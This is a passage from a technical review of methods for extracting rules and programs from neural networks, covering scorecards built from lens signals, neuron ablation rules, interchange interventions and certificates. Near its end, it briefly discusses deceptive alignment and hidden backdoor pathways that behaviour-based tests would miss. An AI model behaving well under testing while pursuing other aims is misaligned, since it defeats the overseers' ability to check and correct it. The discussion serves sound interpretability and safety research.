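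The results on two-class tasks also hold for other models. Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure on four of the tasks (tweets, film reviews, formality and toxicity) with two larger Qwen models and one model each from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Across the 24 combinations of task and model, including the original model, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%, and the scorecard always beat the word rule, by 11.5 to 35.5 points. Average fidelity per model ranged from 86.4% for Llama to 90.0% for Gemma. Among the Qwen models, the average fell slightly with size, from 89.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 87.7% at 4 billion. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, and they do not include sarcasm, where the original rule did worst. The largest language models also have far more parameters than any model tested here.

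### The smallest number of signals

Gao and colleagues define the minimum state budget, K*, as the fewest signals a rule can use and still disagree with the classifier on no more than a chosen share of texts, the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, K* is the fewest signals that give at least 90% fidelity.

Computing K* exactly is impractical in general because the problem includes set cover, the well-known hard problem of picking the fewest sets that together include every item. Here, the items are the texts that the classifier accepts, and each signal corresponds to the set of texts for which it is on. If the classifier rejects only one text, and no signal is on for that text, a perfect rule must use signals that together cover every accepted text. No known method always finds the smallest such collection quickly.

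Gao and colleagues therefore bound K* from above and below. If a rule reaches 90% with K signals, K* is at most K. For the lower bound, they test every single signal and every pair. If none reaches 90%, K* is at least 3. The search omits signals that are on for fewer than 3% of texts. Adding one of these signals to a rule can change its answer only on texts where the signal is on, so each could add less than 3 percentage points.

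| | Best single signal | Best pair | K* for 90% fidelity | Best pair on test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 96.7% | 97.7% | 1 | 96.7% |
| Toxicity | 83.2% | 90.5% | 2 | 86.3% |
| Formality | 85.3% | 89.8% | 3 | 87.3% |
| Film reviews | 77.7% | 82.3% | 3 or more | 81.2% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 72.2% | 78.8% | 3 or more | 77.5% |
| Sarcasm | 62.9% | 67.6% | 3 or more | 63.7% |

For spam, toxicity and formality, the top K* signals in J-Miner's ranking were enough to reach 90%, so it found the smallest possible rule without an exhaustive search. When the rules used literal words instead of internal signals, K* was at least 3 on every task.

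These values are exact only for the texts used to build the rules. The best pair for toxicity reached 90.5% on those texts but 86.3% on the test texts, so two signals may not be enough for 90% on new comments. For formality, the best pair missed 90% by about five texts out of 2,400, so K* would have been 2 with a tolerance of 11% instead of 10%. K* also depends on the readout that supplies the signals and on the form of the rule. It measures how compactly a scorecard can summarise the classifier's decisions with signals from this lens, and a different lens could give a different number for the same classifier.

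### Which part of the rule belongs to this classifier

A rule with 88.8% fidelity might have captured something particular to the classifier, or it might just be a sensible rule for the task. To test this, Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 signals but refitted the weights to the dataset's labels. The new scorecards had almost the same fidelity, matching the classifier on 88.7% of texts.

Agreement on the classifiers' errors should show a larger difference. The six classifiers made 281 errors on the test texts. The original scorecards, fitted to the classifiers' decisions, repeated 186 of them (66.2%), and the scorecards refitted to the labels repeated 179 (63.7%). This seven-error difference could easily be due to chance. The word rules repeated 143 (50.9%).

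The weights changed so little because three quarters of the construction texts were also the classifier's training texts, and a fine-tuned classifier usually gets most of its training texts right. On these texts its decisions must have nearly matched the dataset's labels, so the two scorecards were fitted to almost the same answers. A better test would fit the rule to new texts, where the classifier makes more mistakes. These texts wouldn't need labels, because the classifier supplies the answers.

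Even so, both scorecards repeat far more of the classifier's errors than an unrelated rule would. Gao and colleagues give the word rule's gold accuracy for four tasks, so for these we can calculate how many errors each rule would share with the classifier if their errors were independent. The classifiers made 208 errors on these tasks. The original scorecards repeated 146 of them, compared with about 31 expected by chance. The word rules repeated 115, but they are wrong so often that we would expect about 74 by chance. The gap between 66.2% and 50.9% therefore understates how much better the scorecards reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

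The scorecards share these errors because their signals come from the classifier's activations. If the classifier represents a harmless comment as hostile, the lens may find "hate" in its activations, and any scorecard that gives "hate" a positive weight will make the same mistake. The weights are close to those we would get by measuring which signals go with the correct label. J-Miner therefore recovers largely a general rule for the task, applied to this classifier's signals.

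Part of the overlap may also come from the dataset. If a comment's label is wrong, the classifier's sensible answer counts as an error, and every sensible rule will repeat it. Stanton and colleagues' control could help here, because errors that the first classifier's own scorecard repeats, but a scorecard fitted to a second classifier's signals does not, would be evidence of something particular to the first classifier.

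The signals may also contain much of the decision already. J-Miner removes the word "negative" but keeps "bad" and "worse", which are near-synonyms for the label in a sentiment task. If fine-tuning has made the classifier mark negative passages with states that resemble "bad", the rule "negative if bad" mostly restates the decision. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the signals come before the decision. Scorecards using only layer 14, the first of the ten layers, reached 83.0% fidelity on tweets, 87.7% on film reviews and 89.0% on toxicity. When they used the lens at the same layer to read the label itself at the word "Decision:", the result matched the classifier's final answer on only 55% to 60% of texts.

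At layer 14, then, the classifier's answer had not yet formed at the position where it would be read out. But a judgement that a particular phrase is negative could already be present at that phrase. In that case, the rule describes how the classifier adds up such judgements but not how it makes them. A useful test would be to fit the same rule to signals from the model before fine-tuning. If those signals worked equally well, most of the knowledge would come from the language model's original training on ordinary text.

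### What a signal's name means

The words on the scorecard usually do not appear in the text, although a reader will naturally take "bad" to mean that the text contains that word, or at least says that something is bad. Gao and colleagues found that, on average, the printed word occurred in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where its signal was on. The share ranged from 1.5% for toxicity to 27.0% for formality.

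The cases without the word also matter more for fidelity. When Gao and colleagues counted a signal as on only if the word was missing from the text, the refitted scorecards still had an average fidelity of 88.6%. When they counted it as on only if the word was present, fidelity dropped to 63.3%, below the word rule's. This is partly because they searched for the exact string of letters, so "hating" in a comment counts as a case without "hate".

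Other cases are harder to interpret. In one toxic comment, the lens detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". "Shameless" expresses contempt, but "dark" doesn't always. The toxicity scorecard also gives a positive weight to "absolutely", which has no obvious connection to toxicity. In the tweet about *Twilight*, the signal "amazing" was active at "soooo", in a sentence that calls the film bad. The lens also averages effects on later positions, so "amazing" may have scored highly because people who write "soooo" often go on to write "amazing". The signal would then mean something like "emphatic and informal".

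Gao and colleagues caution that a name only identifies an event in the readout and should not be taken in its ordinary sense. Likewise, "not bad" in a Boolean rule means only that "bad" was not among the lens's top three words anywhere, not that the text is favourable.

Some signals can't be traced to a word in the text. When Gao and colleagues ignored the readings at tokens without letters or digits, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 84.7% on toxicity and from 84.3% to 80.5% on tweets. Most of the loss on toxicity came from ignoring the readings at sentence-ending punctuation, such as exclamation marks and question marks. Because attention moves information between positions, a signal at the end of a sentence may reflect everything before it.

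We should therefore treat the names as hypotheses. To test the name "hate", we could collect several hundred texts in which the signal is on, ask people who cannot see the name to describe what the texts share, and check their descriptions against new texts. The scorecard meets one of Lipton's criteria because a person can work through its 16 additions. Until somebody tests the names this way, it does not meet his criterion that every parameter should make sense by itself.

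### Deleting the words behind a signal

If a signal matters to the classifier, deleting the words that activate it should change the classifier's output. To test this, Gao and colleagues took the active signal with the largest effect on the scorecard for each text and noted which way the score should move without it. If "hate" counts towards "toxic", for example, removing it should make the text look less toxic. They then deleted the words where the lens had found the signal and measured the change in the classifier's margin between the two labels. For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words from the same text.

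| | Texts tested | Moved as predicted, guided deletion | Moved as predicted, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 164 of 300 | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Sarcasm | 545 of 600 | 68.4% | 61.7% |
| Toxicity | 219 of 600 | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Formality | 263 of 600 | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 401 of 600 | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Film reviews | 482 of 600 | 51.5% | 39.0% |

The guided deletions did better on every task, by an average of 12.5 points, and none of the six differences is likely to be due to chance. But on film reviews, the margin did not move as predicted in nearly half of the cases, even though the researchers had chosen the scorecard's most important signal. Over all six tasks, the predicted direction was wrong almost 40% of the time. The test also covers only about 63% of the texts, leaving out, for example, those with no active signal and those where the deletion would have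 removed at least half of the words.

In the most striking example, removing "dark" and "shameless" from the toxic comment changed the margin from +7.00 to −6.13, so the classifier now called the comment non-toxic. The scorecard's total also changed sign. Removing "won" and "best" changed neither decision. We would expect this if the classifier used the "hate" signal, but also from any competent toxicity classifier, because "shameless" is an insult and "won" is not. Many randomly chosen words carry little meaning, so a method can beat random deletion just by choosing emotive words. A harder baseline would be to delete the words ranked highest by an existing attribution method, which estimates how much each word contributed to a decision.

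Deleting words can also change several signals at once. In the same example, three other signals switched off along with "hate". Gao and colleagues therefore claim only that the lens finds words that matter to the classifier, not that any single signal causes its decisions. To show that a signal causes a decision, researchers would have to change the internal state directly without changing the text.

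### The same rules without readable names

J-Miner's selection and fitting steps work with any source of yes/no signals. Gao and colleagues tried two others, the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder, on tweets, film reviews, formality and toxicity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a state vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

The first part of the autoencoder turns the state vector into 16,384 numbers, called latents, and sets all but the 32 largest to zero. The second part rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions that belong to those 32 latents. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Because only 32 latents may be used at a time, each tends to specialise in some recurring feature of the data. Gao and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each task. They counted a latent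 as on if it reached, anywhere in the text, at least half of its highest construction value.

| | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Sparse autoencoder | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 91.8% | 93.3% | 61.0% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 78.7% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 84.3% | 86.2% | 81.7% | 62.3% |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 69.8% |
| Mean | 89.9% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 68.0% |

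All three readouts give about the same fidelity, so the result does not depend on the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens does, however, give the signals more readable names. Of its 64 selected signals, 63 had complete English words as names. With the logit lens, only 24 did. Another 29 had names in other scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese, and 11 had fragments such as "erci" and "pekt". Some of the foreign words may have sensible meanings, which Gao and colleagues' count of English words would miss. The autoencoder's latents have only numbers, so somebody would have to study the texts that activate each one and write a description.

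A scorecard made partly of fragments like "pekt" thus agrees with the classifier as often as one made of English words. This is evidence that the readable names don't explain the high fidelity. Each signal is in effect a direction in activation space, and the scorecard works as long as it has enough directions that vary with the decision. J-Miner's selection step matters a great deal, since 16 signals taken at random from the Jacobian lens gave a fidelity about 20 points lower than the 16 with the largest gaps.

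The autoencoder looks like the best readout for fidelity on three of the four tasks, though it has to be trained separately for each one. The Jacobian lens is more convenient for a rule that people need to discuss, but its familiar words could also make them more confident about what a signal means than the evidence allows. An autoencoder latent has only a number, such as 9,412, which doesn't suggest a meaning before anyone has investigated it.

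### Rules over individual neurons

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method that uses single units as its signals and names them in its last step. It first looks for units that behave consistently within a class. Suppose four units have the on/off pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 for one picture of a dog and 1, 1, 1, 0 for another. The patterns differ only in the second unit, so the shared pattern is 1, *, 1, 0, where the star means "either". With many pictures, a unit gets a definite state if it has that state in a large enough share of them, such as 95%.

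NeuroLogic then picks the units in the preceding layer that contribute most to the class, measured by their average activation multiplied by the connecting weight. It learns a threshold for each of these units, which gives a true-or-false condition such as "unit 212 exceeds 0.7", and combines the conditions into rules with AND and OR. For example, a rule might assign an input to a class if conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold, or if condition 4 does.

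The last phase, which Geng and colleagues call grounding, links the conditions to the input. In a small network with only ordinary hidden units, a condition on a first-layer unit is already an inequality in the input features, as in the exact conversions to decision trees. If the data suit it, an optimisation method can replace that inequality with tests on single features. Large image networks transform the input too many times for this, so NeuroLogic searches for regions of a picture whose removal makes a condition false, and a person looks at many such regions and names what they show. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, this produced a rule that identifies dogs by "nose", "legs" and "ears". According to Gao and colleagues, a later version of NeuroLogic names its neurons with keyword templates.

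NeuroLogic's names have somewhat better evidence behind them than J-Miner's, because each comes from an experiment on the input. A region gets the name "ears" only if the condition fails without it. But people choose the names after looking at a limited number of pictures. Barez and colleagues report that single units in large networks often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a unit that responds to ears in pictures of dogs might respond to something else in pictures of furniture. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce this mixing by replacing units with a larger number of more specialised directions.

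The two methods also differ in how closely their rules resemble a step the network takes. NeuroLogic's conditions for ResNet are about the activations that the last layer adds up to produce the class scores, so its rule is a simplified version of that addition. J-Miner's scorecard has no such counterpart, because the classifier doesn't list the top three words at every position, merge the lists across ten layers and add up 16 weights. Unlike those lists, neurons are part of the network, so a researcher can switch them off while keeping the input the same. MechaRule, a method that Gao and colleagues mention, searches for small groups of neurons whose removal disrupts the behaviour that a rule describes.

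## Tests of whether program and network compute alike

Here are two programs for the rule "at least two of a, b and c are 1":

```
program 1:  s = a + b;  output 1 if s + c is at least 2, otherwise 0
program 2:  t = b + c;  output 1 if a + t is at least 2, otherwise 0
```

Two programs that add a, b and c in different orders, one starting with a + b and the other with b + c, give the same output on all eight inputs, so we cannot tell which one a network follows by comparing decisions. Suppose we suspect that one of the network's hidden units holds the intermediate sum. We run the network on (0, 1, 1), but overwrite that unit with the value it takes on (1, 0, 0). If the unit holds a + b, its new value is 1, the rest of the network adds c = 1 for a total of 2, and the output is 1. If it holds b + c, its new value is 0, the rest of the network adds a = 0 for a total of 0, and the output is 0.

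### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced this experiment, the interchange intervention, in 2020. It shows more than reading the unit's value would, because a unit can hold a + b without any later step using it. Huang and colleagues pruned transformers, and Gao and colleagues deleted words. The interchange intervention also shows more than these removals, because it tests which value a component passes on.

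Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the program predicts. With eight inputs there are 64 ordered pairs, each with one input for the run and one to supply the unit's value. If the unit holds a + b, program 1 predicts all 64 outcomes correctly. Program 2, which describes the unit wrongly, still predicts 40 of them (62.5%). An interchange accuracy of 60% can therefore be weak evidence that a program describes the network correctly, although testing ten randomly chosen swaps would reveal program 2's error more than 99% of the time.

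A program that passes every swap is a causal abstraction of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally, building on earlier work by Geiger and others. The definition requires a map from the network's internal states to the values of the program's variables, under which changing a variable in the program has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In the strictest version, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls constructive, each variable has its own group of units, with no overlap between groups.

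That version is too strict for distributed representations. Write s for a + b, and suppose one unit holds s + 2c and another holds 2s − c. Neither unit holds s alone, but the first plus twice the second is always 5s. We can therefore convert the two activations into s and c, swap only s, and convert back. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search looks for such conversions. It starts from a proposed program and adjusts the conversion step by step until the network's outputs after each swap match the program's as closely as possible. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on new swaps.

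### Rules tied to single neurons

MechaRule looks for neurons whose removal changes a language model's behaviour, then learns a rule for when each removal matters. It doesn't need a complete program to start from. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) tested it on arithmetic prompts such as "17 + 25 =", with operands up to 299, to explain whether the model answered correctly.

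MechaRule first has a language model compare prompts the tested model got right with prompts it got wrong, and suggest conditions that might separate them, such as "the first operand is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A rule learner combines the conditions into rules that predict success. Each rule divides the prompts into those it covers and those it doesn't, and MechaRule measures how removing neurons affects the tested model on each set.

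A "neuron" here is one of the numbers that a layer's hidden units jointly add to the residual stream. MechaRule removes a neuron by replacing it with its average value while the model generates its answer. A neuron counts as influential if, allowing for sampling error, removing it may change at least 20% of the outcomes in either set.

Testing tens of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so MechaRule removes them in groups. If removing a group changes too few outcomes, the search rules out every neuron in it. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests each half. With one influential neuron among 1,024, this takes 21 tests. For each neuron found, the rule learner then looks for a rule that predicts which outcomes will change when that neuron is removed.

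| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, nothing removed | 71.8% | 55.2% | 2.0% |
| Influential neurons found | 135 | 40 | 310 |
| Neurons with a good rule, scored on held-out prompts | 114 | 12 | 115 |
| Neurons with a good rule, fitted and scored on all prompts | 41 | 10 | 224 |
| Correct answers that some removal makes wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers that some removal makes right | 72.8% | 48.6% | 11.7% |

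A rule counts as good if its predictions correlate with the outcomes at 0.70 or higher. For Qwen2-7B, 114 rules met this threshold on held-out prompts, but only 41 did when the rule learner fitted and scored them on all the prompts. The second test should have been easier, so the higher figure may partly reflect which prompts ended up in the test set.

The figures of 100% come from a lenient test. It counts an answer if removing any one of the neurons found makes it wrong, so each correct answer from Qwen2-7B has 135 chances to fail. Some neurons also affect almost every answer. Removing a single neuron in an early layer of Qwen2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to 3% or less on the prompts used for the search. A detailed rule adds little for a neuron like that. Still, most of the 135 neurons seem specific to arithmetic, because only nine were also influential in a second, unrelated task.

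Sovrano and colleagues compared the search with removing each candidate neuron individually. The search needed 2% to 4% as many removals. Across the three models, it found 456 of the 596 neurons whose removal could make correct answers wrong, including all 89 that changed at least half of the outcomes. But it found only 24 of the 207 neurons whose removal could correct wrong answers. It probably missed the rest because removing hundreds of neurons at once rarely corrects an answer, even if removing one of them alone would, so the search discards the group too early.

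Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the neurons are necessary for the behaviour. Suppose removing a neuron changes the answer mainly when the result is between 175 and 200. The neuron may detect results in that range, or it may contribute to every sum but be needed only for those. To test which explanation is right, we could give the neuron its value from a prompt whose result is outside the range and check whether the answer changes as the first explanation predicts. The rules predict when removing a neuron changes the answer but don't compute sums, so they are not a program for arithmetic.

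### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

Interchange interventions ruled out program 2 because we had fixed in advance which unit to test. Researchers usually have to search for both the program and the part of the network that implements it, and then many combinations can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

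There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. We could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or we could check whether the first is true but not the second, or the second but not the first. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas. They tested two of them on the trained network and found 159 ways to match a formula's steps to groups of units with 100% interchange accuracy. Both formulas had perfect matches, so the test could not determine which one the network used, or where.

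They also tried the opposite order, which is common in research on transformers. They first looked for parts of the network that give the right outputs when run alone, then for logical operations that fit the activations of each part's units. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 explanations each and 45,543 in total. The test these explanations passed was easier than the one the 159 matches passed, because it didn't involve swapping any values.

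The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four operations.

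These are toy networks, and the counts may not carry over to language models. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working parts in its last few small layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one, because several can be equally simple. One extra unit is also a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

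One reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, if two programs correctly predict the effect of every intervention an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. This reply is sensible for someone who wants to control a network, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the chosen program is the one the network runs.

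### Maps that can fit almost any program

A program can also match a network only because the conversion between the network's activations and the program's variables is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, every program for a task matches every network that solves it if any reversible conversion is allowed. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough layers and units for the program's steps.

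We can see roughly why from the two programs above. If a layer's activations differ for every input, a complicated enough conversion can determine which input produced them. It can then calculate b + c itself, even if the network never does. After a swap, it can return whatever activations lead to the output that program 2 predicts. The interchange accuracy is then 100%, but the conversion has done the computation that we attribute to the network.

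Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that such conversions can be learned. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The program checks which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. With a flexible conversion, this program matched language models that had never learned the task, including untrained models with random weights, for which interchange accuracy was 100%.

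Interchange accuracy was low when the swaps used to test the conversion involved different names from those used to fit it. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable conversion exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. A high score on new kinds of input is therefore much better evidence that the program and network compute alike than a high score on inputs similar to those used for fitting. Repeating the whole search on an untrained network of the same design would also show how much of the score is due to training.

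### A dispute over dormant pathways

A simple conversion can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that distributed alignment search can produce "interpretability illusions", in which a swap activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, discuss their example, a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x, and its output is

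0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero. The activations are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. In the run on x = 1, we replace the sum of the first two units, rather than the value of a single unit, with its value from the run on x = 5, and divide the change equally between the two units. The sum rises from 1 to 5, so each unit rises by 2 and the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

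This is what we would expect if the first two units carried x to the output. But the effect passes entirely through the second unit, which never changes in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues proposed a test to catch such cases. It splits the swapped quantity into a part that the output weights transmit and a part that they don't. If swapping only the first part has a much smaller effect than the full swap, they count the result as an illusion.

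Wu and colleagues show that this test also rejects the correct answer. Swapping the third unit alone changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping only the part that the output weights respond to changes it to 1.8, so the third unit would also count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues also doubt that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in GPT-2, an early language model. In the hidden layers where the illusions were supposed to occur, interchange accuracy was 0% to 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues think scores this low mean the search found nothing.

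Their calculation refutes the test, but the state (3, 2, 1) is still a poor guide to how the network copies x. We can't reject it just because no input produces it, since swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. A better check might be whether the units that transmit the effect vary in normal runs, as the third unit does and the second doesn't. Wu and colleagues would call a pathway like the one through the second unit a fact about the network, not an illusion. That is fair if we want to know what the network could do, but a program meant to describe its ordinary decisions should leave the pathway out.

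### Simpler maps and comparisons between networks

Most researchers restrict the conversion to linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of activations. Linear maps cannot recognise individual inputs and look up answers, so Sutter and colleagues' proof does not apply to them. In their experiments, interchange accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task, while with the most flexible maps it was nearly perfect from the start. Interchange accuracy with linear maps still sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task.

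Restricting the maps to linear ones is reasonable only if networks store the relevant values linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a large trained language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks that repeat sequences do. Linear maps can also find false pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. As the researchers allowed more flexible maps, they were more likely to find absurd results, such as the gender of a sentence's subject controlling whether the verb is singular or plural. The simplest maps, pure rotations, found nothing meaningful in harder tasks.

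In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same method without having to describe it, as a program or otherwise. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure similarity by how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If the two networks share a method, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants. If each is always more similar to its own variants, they probably use different methods. The congruity score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

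Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their decisions hardly distinguished them. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. In language models completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, average congruity was at least 0.73 within both the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found that the two families solve this task differently.

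Researchers could use congruity as a new test for extracted programs by turning a RASP program back into a transformer, with a tool such as Tracr, and measuring whether it works like the original. A low score would count against the program, but a high score would be weaker evidence in its favour, because Méloux and colleagues found that one network can match several incompatible programs. The method also requires researchers to partly analyse each network first, to find which components they can change without affecting its behaviour.

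### What a BlockCert certificate guarantees

The tests so far depend on choices of inputs, swaps and thresholds that a reader may find hard to check. In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) proposes that researchers publish extracted components with a certificate that anyone can verify by computer. For each layer of a transformer, the certificate records the prompts used, the extracted layer's average and largest errors, and the thresholds for passing. It also contains a digital fingerprint of every file, so that nobody can replace the extracted layer after the test without being detected. A separate program reruns the test and compares the results.

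Andric tested the system on GPT-2 and two Llama-type models. When he replaced all 22 layers of one of these, TinyLlama, with extracted layers, the model predicted text as well as before, to within rounding error. But the extracted layers contained the original weights, copied into a new file format, so the experiment shows that the certificates work but not that a simpler program can replace a layer. Andric acknowledges that making a calculation explicit does not make it understandable.

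A certificate also covers only the prompts listed in it. For TinyLlama, these were four short prompts with 90 tokens in total, plus ten harder ones with 251. A layer can pass even if its output is noticeably wrong for up to 6% of tokens. The certificate records no interventions, though checking each layer's output separately is a stricter test than comparing final decisions.

Andric proves a theorem that bounds the whole model's error using the errors of its layers. Let εᵢ be the largest error of layer i on any input, and let Lᵢ be the most by which layer i can magnify a difference in its input. The final error is at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the L of every later layer. For two layers, each with ε = 0.01 and L = 3, the bound is 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 = 0.04.

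A computer has verified the proof, but the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The theorem requires the largest error over all possible inputs, while the certificates record only the largest error on the prompts tested. The magnification limits that Andric calculated for five of TinyLlama's layers are all above 100,000. If the other layers are similar, the theorem allows an error in the first layer to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰, so it rules out almost nothing. The certificates are still useful as a record of exactly what a researcher tested, and they would work equally well for a short program that replaces a layer.

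### When the inner steps matter to a user

Someone who wants a program to make the same decisions as a network, on the same kinds of input, doesn't need to know whether the program follows the same steps. Programs 1 and 2 are equally good if the sensors always report 0 or 1 and nobody changes the network. The steps also don't matter for questions about decisions alone, such as those Schlüter answered with exact trees.

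The steps matter as soon as someone changes the network or a part of it fails. Suppose the unit that holds a + b gets stuck at 1. The network now raises the alarm exactly when c is 1. An engineer relying on program 2, where the damaged unit holds b + c, would expect an alarm exactly when a is 1. Relying on the wrong program could also lead someone to edit the wrong component or monitor a unit for information it doesn't carry. For these purposes, the most useful test is to intervene on the component the engineer plans to change and see whether the program predicts the result.

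A program that passes causal tests on familiar inputs may still predict the network's output incorrectly on new ones. In the alarm example, the counting program passes every swap test between inputs of 0s and 1s, but it can disagree with the counting network on fractional readings.

Matching decisions are least reassuring when a network may behave differently outside the test. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing other aims. A program fitted to its test decisions would describe only the good behaviour. Researchers may be able to activate a hidden behaviour by overwriting internal states, without knowing which input triggers it. But if they find a pathway that no known input activates, they cannot tell from the intervention alone whether it is a real backdoor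 or, like the second unit in the copying network, a pathway that no input could activate.

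## Using extracted rules without the source network

An engineer who plans to switch off the source network needs a program that is useful on its own. Evidence that a program meets this need can be weak or strong.

### What would count as reuse

The easiest test is whether the program runs without the network. A TREPAN tree does, because it takes the same inputs as the network. J-Miner's scorecards do not, because their 16 signals come from the classifier's activations. But a program that always answers "no" would also pass this test, so a good further check is to compare the program with a student model of equal size that learns from the same network but contains no rule. If the student does just as well, the rule may still be easier to inspect, but it isn't the reason for the good performance.

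A harder test is to run the rule on new kinds of input, such as longer strings or larger grids. If it still works, it describes something more general than the sample it was fitted to. We can also edit the rule and check whether the result matches our prediction. If we change "at least two sensors" to "at least three" in the alarm program, the alarm should sound only when all three sensors are on.

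The strongest evidence would be that another system or a person does better with the rule than without it. Little such evidence exists for people. In apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

A program could pass all of these tests while often disagreeing with its source network, because none of them measures fidelity.

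### A text reader in place of the classifier

Gao and colleagues tried to make J-Miner's scorecards work without the classifier. They kept the 16 signals and their weights fixed and trained a small network, the reader, to predict from the text which signals would be on. The reader has 33 million parameters, about one twenty-fourth as many as the classifier. It gives each signal a probability, counts those at 0.5 or above as on, and passes the result to the scorecard.

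The researchers trained two versions. One learned only to predict the signals. The other also learned to match the classifier's probabilities for the two labels, using an extra output that they removed after training. In both versions, the scorecard still makes the final decision. For comparison, they trained a plain student, which has the same text-encoding network but outputs the decision directly.

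The first four numeric columns show fidelity to the classifier on the test texts. The last two show the F1 score for how well each reader reproduces the classifier's own signals (1 is perfect).

| | Classifier's own signals | Reader trained on signals | Reader trained on signals and verdicts | Plain student | Signal F1, signals only | Signal F1, signals and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
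| Spam | 98.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| Formality | 95.3% | 92.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.738 | 0.696 |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 0.682 | 0.672 |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 92.7% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 84.3% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 0.571 | 0.564 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 84.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 0.466 | 0.363 |
| Mean | 88.8% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0.686 | 0.655 |

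The combined system passes the easiest test, which is running without the classifier. Its average fidelity differs from the plain student's by half a point, and Gao and colleagues found no significant difference on any task. Routing every decision through 16 signals therefore had no measurable effect on fidelity.

The table also shows, surprisingly, that the scorecard agrees with the classifier more often when it gets imperfect copies of the signals than when it gets the real ones. Training on verdicts raises this agreement further but makes the copies worse on every task.

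### When a wrong signal changes the decision

The readers make many mistakes. The version trained only on signals gets all 16 signals right for 18.4% of texts and averages 3.7 wrong per text. Most of these mistakes do not change the decision, and Gao and colleagues derive a condition that explains why.

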